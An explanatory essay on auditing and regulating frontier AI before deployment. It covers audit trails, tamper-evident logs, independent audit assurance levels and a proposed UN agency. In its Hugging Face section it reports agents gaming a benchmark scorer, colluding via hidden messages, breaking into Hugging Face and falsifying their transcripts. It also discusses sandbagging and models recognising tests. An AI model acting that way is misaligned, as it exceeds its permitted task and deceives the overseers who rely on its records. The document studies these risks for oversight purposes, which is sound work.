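# Auditing and Regulating AI Before Deployment, and the Case for a United Nations AI Agency

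## The proposal: records, independent checks, national regulators and an international body

Pre-deployment regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), which is found in proposals and increasingly in laws, requires a company to show that a powerful AI system is acceptably safe before putting it to use. In the fullest version, the company keeps records of how it built and tested the system, outside experts check the company's safety claims, a national regulator sets and enforces the rules, and an international body helps regulators in different countries work to the same standards. Governments already regulate aircraft in roughly this way. For AI, most of this arrangement is not yet in place, and neither companies nor governments agree on how much of it they want.

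Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway, put the whole proposal into one short text on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) runs to fewer than 300 words before the signatures. The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission, and that leading scientists and executives feared development could outrun society's ability to manage the risks. They made three demands:

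- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, by qualified evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also see to it that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
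- UN member states should look into founding an international institution, building on what exists already. It would write standards, make verification possible and call states together once a model passes a set level of capability.

The signatories used the word "mandatory" in their demand on companies but did not specify which authority would impose the requirement. They asked states only to "explore" the international institution. They also did not ask for prior approval, a rule that forbids deployment until an authority has consented. A company could therefore run the tests, get bad results and deploy anyway without violating the text.

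### Who signed, and what followed

Counts of the signatories differ, partly because some reports count people and others count countries, and partly because the text stayed open for endorsement. At the launch, Stubb's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). There were two more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission rather than for a country. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. The latest available count is the Norwegian government's, which by 25 September listed 26 countries plus von der Leyen, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

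The list includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. France joined on 23 September. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Italy and Poland were not on the list on 25 September. Perspektif noted that von der Leyen's signature did not mean that every EU country supported the text. The American and Chinese absences matter most, because companies in those two countries build most of the world's frontier models. Støre has acknowledged that both countries would have to take part for international control to succeed.

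That acknowledgement comes from *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), which also collected Norwegian criticism of the Call. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, said the Call had no treaty, obligation or possible sanctions behind it, and described it as a promise to want to make rules. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, said Støre's signature does not steer what an American company develops. Both are right about the Call's legal force, though Goodwin said such appeals might be worth something in the long run.

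There has been some follow-up to the Call, though two months is too short to judge its long-term effect. Nine governments and nine companies signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. The governments included the United Kingdom and Japan, neither of which had signed the Call when it came out. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or any Chinese developer. The signatories cited the Call and took up independent evaluation, common standards and incident reporting. However, developers promised to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which falls short of mandatory testing, and the declaration contains no plan for a new international institution.

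The UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Call, though a Finnish minister is not a neutral judge of that. A day later, Euronews published *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The proposal therefore has political support and, for now, a rough deadline, but it is not yet binding internationally.

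### What each layer does and what it rests on

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level that exists at the time. A model that qualifies this year may not qualify next year, because better ones have appeared. Any rule that applies to frontier models therefore needs regular updating.

Deployment means putting an AI system to use. External deployment is release to customers or the public, and internal deployment is use inside the company that built the system, for example to write software or run experiments. The distinction matters in law because if "pre-deployment testing" covers only external deployment, a company may work for months with a model that nobody outside has examined. Internal use can be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal test. In Paris, the developers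 committed to shutdown mechanisms that also cover training and internal use, which makes the later text clearer on this point than the Call.

The lowest layer is the audit trail, a time-stamped record of what people did to an AI system and what the system did, which a company keeps so that others can later reconstruct events. It might contain the model version, the tests staff ran and their results, the name of whoever approved the release, and a log of the commands the system issued once in use. The Call does not mention audit trails, but its other demands would make little sense without them. Evaluators with "sufficient access" need something to examine, and governments can share the details of an incident only if someone recorded them.

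The proposal adds two kinds of checks to these records, evaluations and independent audits. An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers may set the model a series of hacking exercises, or spend a week trying to get it to comply with requests it refuses. In an independent audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check a developer's safety claims, systems and practices against a standard, so a company could fail an audit even if its model did well in an evaluation. An auditor would want to know whether the company ran the hacking exercises on the version it later released, whether the testers had enough time, and how managers responded to bad results.

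Both kinds of check separate a safety claim from the evidence for it. "Our model will not help anyone make a biological weapon" is a claim. The evidence might be transcripts of several hundred attempts by trained biologists to get such help, along with the date, the model version and the safeguards that were active. Those transcripts would show only that these biologists, in the time they had, did not succeed against this version. An outsider who sees only the company's summary cannot tell how far the claim goes beyond the evidence. If the company never kept the transcripts, an auditor can do little more than repeat the claim.

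An auditor can report a failure but cannot compel anyone to correct it. Enforcement requires a regulator, a public authority with legal power to demand documents, impose fines or, under stricter schemes, stop a release. A regulator is also the natural body to receive incident reports, which are notices that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. It needs auditors to report findings against a known standard, because an auditor's general dissatisfaction is a poor basis for a fine. It also needs each company to keep records good enough to support a finding that the company disputes.

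AI safety institutes differ from regulators. They are government bodies that test advanced models and develop better ways to test them, usually without power over the companies. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two governments say they will explore having AISI and its Norwegian partner, AI Norway, share good practice in testing and evaluation and exchange knowledge about the abilities and risks of advanced systems. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations. These institutes can give regulators technical judgement that few public authorities have on staff.

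The international body would have the least direct contact with AI systems and would depend on every other layer. The Call's signatories want states to meet when a model crosses a capability threshold. Suppose the threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended network with no human help. Several things have to happen first, and if any of them fails, the states will meet late or not at all. Someone has to test a model for that ability, and the company's records have to show that the test was fair. A regulator needs the right to see the result, and its government has to be willing to share it with other countries, even if it embarrasses a leading national company or points to a military advantage. The countries also have to measure the ability in the same way, or they will disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

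Governments have so far done most on the last condition, common measurement. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of them agreed to link their institutes in a network. In Paris, the signatories recognised the role of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in making results comparable between countries, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Getting governments to share sensitive findings is harder. On this, the signatories only recognised the value of sharing information on serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

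### The comparison with airliners

Civil aviation has all four layers. Airliners carry flight recorders, which store instrument readings and cockpit sound so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. Before an airline may carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer must show an authority that the design meets airworthiness standards, a process called certification. National aviation authorities, such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States, issue the certificates and can ground a fleet. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency established by a 1944 treaty, sets the standards that member states write into their own law.

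ICAO audits how well states supervise aviation, but does not certify or ground aircraft itself. States that meet the common standards accept one another's certificates, so an aircraft from one country can land in another without repeating all its tests. ICAO's job is more modest than "international regulator" suggests, and it can do that job only because there are competent national authorities.

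AI differs from aviation in a way that matters for the whole proposal, because the product keeps changing after release. An aircraft manufacturer that alters a certified design has to go back to the authority. AI developers routinely adjust a model's behaviour after launch, loosen or tighten its safeguards and connect it to new tools, and customers may train it further for their own purposes. A test result describes one version in one set-up, and how far it carries over to the next version is a matter of judgement. An authority that required a full new audit after every change would soon build up a long backlog.

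An AI model can also be copied, which makes it harder to withdraw than an airliner, a single registered object that an authority can locate and ground. A model is a file of numbers, called parameters, that anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download, run and modify this file, so no authority can recall every copy. Users can also remove the safeguards, a risk the Paris signatories acknowledged while defending the benefits of open-weight development for research and safety work.

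Models change, so a check before release goes out of date and somebody has to keep checking afterwards. But a check after release may come too late, because models can be copied. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can still withdraw it, so later checks on it are still largely useful. For an open-weight model, nearly everything depends on what testers find before release.

That makes it important to know whether audits reveal danger. A company might keep complete records, give auditors access and pass, but still release a dangerous model because nobody knew how to test for the danger. Even if audits work well enough, there is still the question of whether deployment should wait for them. Waiting delays the benefits of a safe model as well as the harm from an unsafe one, and competitors in other countries may not wait. The UN's role is even less certain. The UN already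 has a scientific panel on AI and a forum where governments discuss the subject, and the states that signed in New York and Paris agreed on common aims without a new agency. Supporters of a UN agency have to show that it could do something states cannot do alone or in smaller groups of their own choosing.

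## Audit trails: what must be recorded and what a record can prove

Each entry in an audit trail should give the time of an event, the person or program that acted, what they did and to which version of the model or data, and the result. Staff or software make the entry when the event happens and do not change it afterwards. They record any correction as a new entry.

An audit trail differs from documentation, which describes how a system works and how the company intends to run it. The company may write documentation after the fact and revise it as often as it likes. If the documentation requires two managers to approve every release, only the audit trail can show whether two managers approved a particular release.

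In live monitoring, people or other AI systems watch a model at work so that they can step in. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering automatic safeguards or human review. An audit trail has to keep even the steps that a monitor could discard as harmless, because the step that mattered often looks harmless until something goes wrong.

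An audit trail records what a model decided but does not explain why. A bank's log may show that version 12 of a credit model rejected an application at 10:04, and which file the model had received, but not the reason for the rejection. Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can preserve that text. It is often the best available evidence of what a model was trying to do, though it may be an incomplete or inaccurate account of the computation that produced the decision.

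### What to record at each stage

Training records mainly need to show what went into a model. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's logging rules, calls for a unique identifier for each dataset and each training run. Engineers who find a fault can then trace the data and settings behind it and check which other models share them.

Evaluation records should include the transcripts, the model version, the active safeguards, the prompts, and the time and tools that testers allowed. They should also include failed and abandoned runs. If a company runs a test ten times and keeps only the best result, its record of the test is misleading even though it describes that one run accurately.

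An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies against offering an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A better record of an approval would name the reviewer and state what they had authority to decide, what should prompt them to intervene and whom they should alert. For a release decision, the record should also list the test results the reviewer had at the time.

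After release, the company needs to record every change to the model, its safeguards or its tools. Otherwise an investigator who learns that the model did something harmful cannot tell which version was running at the time.

Agents need the most detailed records because they act for long periods with little supervision. An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests for other software to, for example, run a command or fetch a web page. The log should record each call, its output, and the permissions the agent had at the time. If the permissions aren't recorded, nobody can tell later whether the agent broke a rule or did what its operators had allowed.

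Ordinary logs cover inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a full list of tool calls can miss how people and agents divided the work. Many serious failures, it argues, come from confusion over who had delegated what to whom, or from oversight that existed only on paper. A log of separate events will not show this unless someone designed it to.

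### What the EU requires

The case for compulsory logs is older than today's AI agents. *Governing AI safety through independent audits* (Gregory Falco, Ben Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) proposed audit trails as one part of an independent audit, along with risk assessment before use and adherence to local law. It compared the logs to aircraft flight recorders, and the systems it considered included self-driving cars. Deciding what to record is fairly easy for a car, which has a fixed set of sensors and controls, but much harder for a present-day agent, which can run almost any command a computer accepts.

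The EU's 2024 AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III), and systems that form part of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). Article 12 governs their design, Article 19 applies to the providers that develop them, and Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use them.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people spot situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring in use. The article leaves the provider to work out which events are relevant, with one exception. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces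 in a crowd, the log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the database against which the system checked people
- the input that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

That minimum would let an investigator find out who confirmed a mistaken match. It would not help much with people the system failed to recognise, because the provider does not have to log inputs that produced no match.

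Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and the European Commission's text of *Article 26* imposes the same duty on deployers in almost the same words. The period can be longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change it. Article 18 requires providers to keep their documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. A job applicant who discovers after a year that a system treated her unfairly may therefore find that the logs of her case are gone, even though the provider still has the system's documentation.

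None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation lets the Commission's AI Office order companies it supervises directly to retain any data and documents it needs to assess compliance, though such an order cannot recover records that a company never made.

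The three articles will also miss much of what frontier developers do. They attach to particular uses rather than to general-purpose models as such, and the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of a research model in an internal test, so these duties would probably not have covered them. (The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which belong with the rest of national and regional law.)

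### Making alterations visible

Anyone who keeps a log can usually rewrite it, and a company that released a model despite bad test results has a reason to make the logged results look better afterwards. Tamper-evident logging does not prevent this, but it lets others detect that someone altered the log.

The method relies on digests. A digest is a short number that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always give the same digest, and any change to the data almost certainly gives a different one. In a tamper-evident log, the computer calculates each record's digest from the record itself and the digest before it:

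digest of record *n* = H(record *n*, digest of record *n* − 1)

H is the rule for calculating each digest, and a toy version is enough to show the effect. Each record gets a single number. The toy rule multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the record's number, and keeps the last three digits, starting from 500. The first record's number is 41, so the calculation gives 7 × 500 + 41 = 3541 and the digest is 541. Suppose somebody later changes record 3 so that the model appears to have completed two hacking exercises instead of nine.

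| Record | Number | Original digest | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training run 41 ends | 41 | 541 | 541 |
| 2. Testing of version 12 begins | 12 | 799 | 799 |
| 3. Model completes 9 hacking exercises | 9, changed to 2 | 602 | 595 |
| 4. Manager number 17 approves release | 17 | 231 | 182 |
| 5. Company gives 30 customers access | 30 | 647 | 304 |

The digests of records 4 and 5 changed too, although nobody touched those records, because each digest depends on the one before. A forger could easily cheat this toy rule by also changing 30 customers to 373, which would bring the last digest back to 647. Real logs use a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which works on the full text of the record. With such a function, there is no publicly known practical way to find a substitute that gives the same digest.

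The chain alone does not protect anyone from the company that keeps it. The company can change record 3, recalculate the later digests and present a log that ends in 304, and every step will check out. An outsider, such as an auditor or a regulator, can detect the change only if they already hold the original final digest, 647. If the company last sent out a digest after record 2, the outsider holds 799, and the company can still rewrite every later record without being detected. An outsider who holds only 647 can tell that the log has changed but not where. One who received all five digests can see that the changes start at record 3.

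A matching digest shows that nobody has altered the log since the outsider received that digest, but it does not show that the log was accurate or complete. If a tester had originally entered two exercises instead of nine, the digest would still match. A company could also run the test five times and enter only the most reassuring result. To catch that, an auditor would need another source, such as bills for computing time that show five runs where the log has one.

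### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face is a hard test for audit trails, because investigators had unusually rich records and some of the agents had been falsifying them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into test software through a specified weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer, found a way to leave one another messages, and began to work together. A large group then attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

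OpenAI let three outside researchers onto its premises for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) rests mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and written reasoning. The researchers established from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, most of them on 11 July.

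Investigators could also follow how work passed between agents. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. The transcripts also gave evidence of motive. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. This would have been very hard to establish from a list of commands alone.

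The researchers could check how complete the records were only because they had two overlapping sets. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. The agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many transcripts lacked small pieces, so METR estimated its coverage of the agents' activity on the board at a little over 90%.

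The records had weaknesses that a better audit trail would have avoided. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate these and check their method against exact times that OpenAI recovered for 20 tool calls. OpenAI had also chosen the first batch of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. When it later supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, the researchers revised their findings considerably. For example, they learned that a recurring term in the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was the name of an agent.

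The falsified entries are the most serious problem. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls that had not happened as shown. In one, an agent appears to run a harmless command and get back output that the command could not have produced. The agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them. Every case METR found was a small and obvious trial, but the researchers could not rule out a more skilful falsification, which would be harder to notice.

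A second recorder that the agents could not reach might have caught the false entries. A chain of digests would not have, because it would have sealed the false entries along with the true ones. Agents could also have altered messages after they were recorded, since by 19 July they had administrator access to the system that held the messages, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July. METR thinks this unlikely but could not rule it out. If someone outside that system had held a digest from 13 July, the researchers could have checked whether any messages from before that date had changed since.

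The researchers never found out why many agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and that this could take weeks or months. That work would need records of the training runs as well as of the agents' actions.

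### Costs and limits of keeping records

A complete log may be too long for anyone to read. Many of the OpenAI transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR saw no sign that the model had lied about what it read, but was not confident it would have noticed. The researchers say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI help. More logging would have made review harder unless the records were also easier to search.

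Trade secrets limit what the public can learn from a log, even when investigators see nearly all of it. OpenAI gave the researchers unredacted transcripts but could remove non-public information from what they published. It let them publish thirty raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in their private report, and withheld some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, but readers cannot check this independently.

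Keeping logs for longer increases the risk to privacy. The log of a chatbot or a recruitment system contains what people typed, and some of that will concern their health, money or families. A longer log gives investigators more evidence, but it also exposes more personal information to thieves and curious employees. A company can, however, delete a record and still keep the log tamper-evident. In the example above, it could erase record 3 and keep its digest, 602. An auditor could still use that digest to calculate 231 and 647 and confirm that the later records had not changed, but would not learn what record 3 had contained.

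Written reasoning gave METR its best evidence of motive, but it may become less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

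## Independent audits: access, independence and degrees of confidence

Even a complete and honest audit trail does little for the public if only the company reads it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts examine such material under controlled conditions and publish conclusions that other people can rely on. These auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks would require "deep, secure access to non-public information".

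The paper has nearly 50 authors. Some work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that already assess AI developers and would gain work if audits became normal. The paper is mainly about closed-weight models, which developers keep on their own servers, and it says that only part of its framework suits open-weight ones.

An audit usually includes evaluations of a model, but it also examines how the developer ran its own tests and decided to release the model. In June 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks through an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR wrote that a more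 confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. This was an evaluation rather than an audit because METR did not examine Anthropic's own testing or its release decision.

Red-teaming is narrower still. Testers try to get a model to do something it should refuse, so the result depends on their skill and how much time they had. Certification ends in a formal yes or no, as it does for a new airliner. An audit can supply the evidence for that decision, or it can list problems without giving a pass or fail. A company's own risk report is what auditors examine. The people who write it know the systems best, but their employer has a stake in the conclusions.

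### Why the auditor should look at the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to focus mainly on the company rather than on a single model. An auditor can be right about one component and still misjudge the risk, a mistake they call an abstraction error. Developers run many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still carry out a long harmful task in small steps that each look harmless.

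Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to its August 2026 risk report, which The Next Web described in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 to April 2026 those filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people with access to these platforms generated around 133 million exchanges. An auditor who tested only the public product during those months could have found the filters working and written an accurate, reassuring report without discovering that they were off for contractors.

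Internal deployment is part of the same problem, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already let outsiders examine it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside these companies.

Auditors also need to examine security, because a thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without any of the safeguards on the public version. They need to know how much computing hardware the company has and how it is used, since a gap in the records might mean poor bookkeeping or an undisclosed training run. They also need to see how the company makes decisions, including who can stop a release, who wrote the safety documents and what pressure those people were under, so that they can judge how far to trust the company's other evidence.

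### What each assurance level allows an auditor to conclude

An "independent audit" could mean anything from two weeks of API access to two years of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit can justify rather than how well the company performed. An audit at a high level could still find that the company's safeguards are terrible.

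AAL-1, limited assurance, covers one AI system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor tests several versions of the model through an API, can read its written reasoning, and can switch some safety filters on and off. The company also provides an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart and interviews with key staff. The auditor must still take much on trust, including the company's account of how it trained the model. METR's 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 had this weakness. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence that the test results were not misleading. An AAL-1 auditor can conclude that a limited search found no serious problem in the system, provided the company's statements were true.

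AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months at least and covers company practice as well as one or more systems. Auditors can remove every safeguard and see part of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, past incidents and the documents behind release decisions. They repeat some of the company's own tests to check whether staff ran them as described. They also compare statistical "signatures" to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, which they would largely have to assume at AAL-1. They still have to trust that the samples are typical and that nobody has withheld important records. They can reasonably conclude that the company's main claims match its practice, but they may miss deliberate deception.

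At AAL-3 (high assurance), a lead auditor stays for several years and brings in specialists. They have full access to all the company's models, including their parameters, and authority to investigate anything that worries them. They also receive detailed logs whose origin they can check cryptographically, building on the tamper-evident records described earlier. They rely much less on the company's word, but must still establish that the logs cover everything the company does. At this level, auditors can judge the risk from the company as a whole and have a fair chance of catching subtle errors and some deception.

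AAL-4 (very high assurance) requires continuous checks designed to expose active attempts to deceive, and a full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance. The auditor accepts almost none of the company's claims without checking them, and can rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" confirmation. The auditor still cannot find dangers that nobody knows how to test for.

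The paper recommends that frontier developers generally start at AAL-1 and that the few with the most capable models reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, its authors considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4, the upper half of the scale, were not yet feasible. They still require research, and nobody could comply with a law that required them today.

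Labels like these matter because people tend to read too much into the word "audit". Financial auditors have long had this problem, because the public thinks a clean audit means there is no fraud, which is more than the auditor promised.

### Kinds of access and their security risks

More access improves an audit but also exposes sensitive material to more people. The table shows this trade-off for the main kinds of access.

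| Access | What an auditor can check | Main security risk | Ways to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released system behaves with its safeguards on | Low, since customers have it too, but a thief can use a stolen key | Spending limits, keys that expire |
| Model without safeguards | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | Someone uses it for a cyberattack or weapons advice | Named testers, a log of every request, access that ends with the audit |
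| Parameters and internal workings | Whether the model hides abilities or recognises tests | Theft of the whole model, which the company cannot reverse | Work on the company's own machines, with copying blocked |
| Staff | Whether people follow the written policy | Disclosure of unrelated secrets, retaliation against staff who speak frankly | Confidential interviews, protection for those who talk |
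| Internal documents | The evidence behind a claim or decision | Leaks of trade secrets or of ways round the safeguards | On-site reading by a few people under strict confidentiality |

The access auditors need depends on the question. Emails and interviews are more useful than a copy of the model for finding out whether managers overruled a safety team. But only access to the model's internals may help auditors detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on tests. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. This would protect secrets, but the auditor would then have to check that system.

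Evaluators can themselves be a security risk. An evaluator that works with several frontier developers may hold secrets from all of them, so attackers who cannot break into the developers' systems may try the evaluator's. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and ran up a large bill, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information and treats both incidents as near-misses.

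Keeping auditors inside the company's own systems lowers that risk. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the team has six people, with company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the same article.

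Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. It also wants them to understand how evaluations go wrong, hold no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. The last condition is hard to meet when evaluators work at Anthropic's desks on its computers, though any arrangement that keeps confidential material on the company's premises has this drawback.

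Other developers accept outside assessment in principle. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, has issued initial best practices for it. Brundage and colleagues welcome these, but their survey of practice up to December 2025 found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, that companies usually set the terms in confidential contracts, and that few outsiders looked at how companies make decisions.

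### A case: METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A review that METR published on 20 October 2026 is a useful test of what outside scrutiny adds. It covered the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July, after calling it very low in February. The main models were Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release and that no customer could have tested.

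Anthropic built its case from eight claims. It argued that the models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. It thought the models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that staff had missed. Misalignment that appeared only in some circumstances was harder to rule out, so the company relied partly on monitoring and other safeguards to prevent it from causing a catastrophe. The limitations it listed included the possibility that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

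*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's work as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced the new access. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. The reviewers say they made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change any of their conclusions.

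Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to the safeguards or alignment training. A model that is safe because it could not carry out a catastrophic plan becomes less safe with each improvement, and developers are working hard on improvements. METR's June test of Mythos 5 had failed to find the upper limit of that model's abilities on software tasks. Anyone who relies on limited capability for safety needs to keep measuring it with tests hard enough to find the limit.

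Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the risk report's conclusion but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Auditors commonly agree with a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, just as a doctor may think a patient is probably healthy but find the scan too blurred to confirm it.

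The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have rated the monitoring too highly, with no way of knowing it. This strongly supports including access to non-public information in the definition of an audit.

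The October review can fairly be called AAL-1 at most, and only if it is read together with METR's separate tests of Mythos 5. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. For that review, Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, along with other material. For its March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) could draw on its own measurements of the model and non-public evidence from Anthropic. The October reviewers had only one document. They saw information about internal monitoring that an AAL-1 auditor might never get, but they did not run tests for the review or check the document against logs and interviews.

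The embedded team's access is closer to AAL-2. METR published its first results on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low for Anthropic's models as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Deeper access produced a more specific and less reassuring finding. However, an AAL-2 audit takes months and covers the company more broadly, whereas this team had been announced only three weeks before the results.

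### Objections to relying on audits

There are too few qualified auditors. Much of the published work on frontier developers comes from METR, which has assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta within about a year. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to others, including Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists and set up a scheme to accredit auditors. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, because they doubt that most governments can recruit enough experts or keep up with the technology. These measures will not produce experienced auditors quickly, and a rapid expansion could fill the field with firms that can do little more than complete a checklist. For the next few years it would make sense to concentrate the most demanding audits on a handful of companies.

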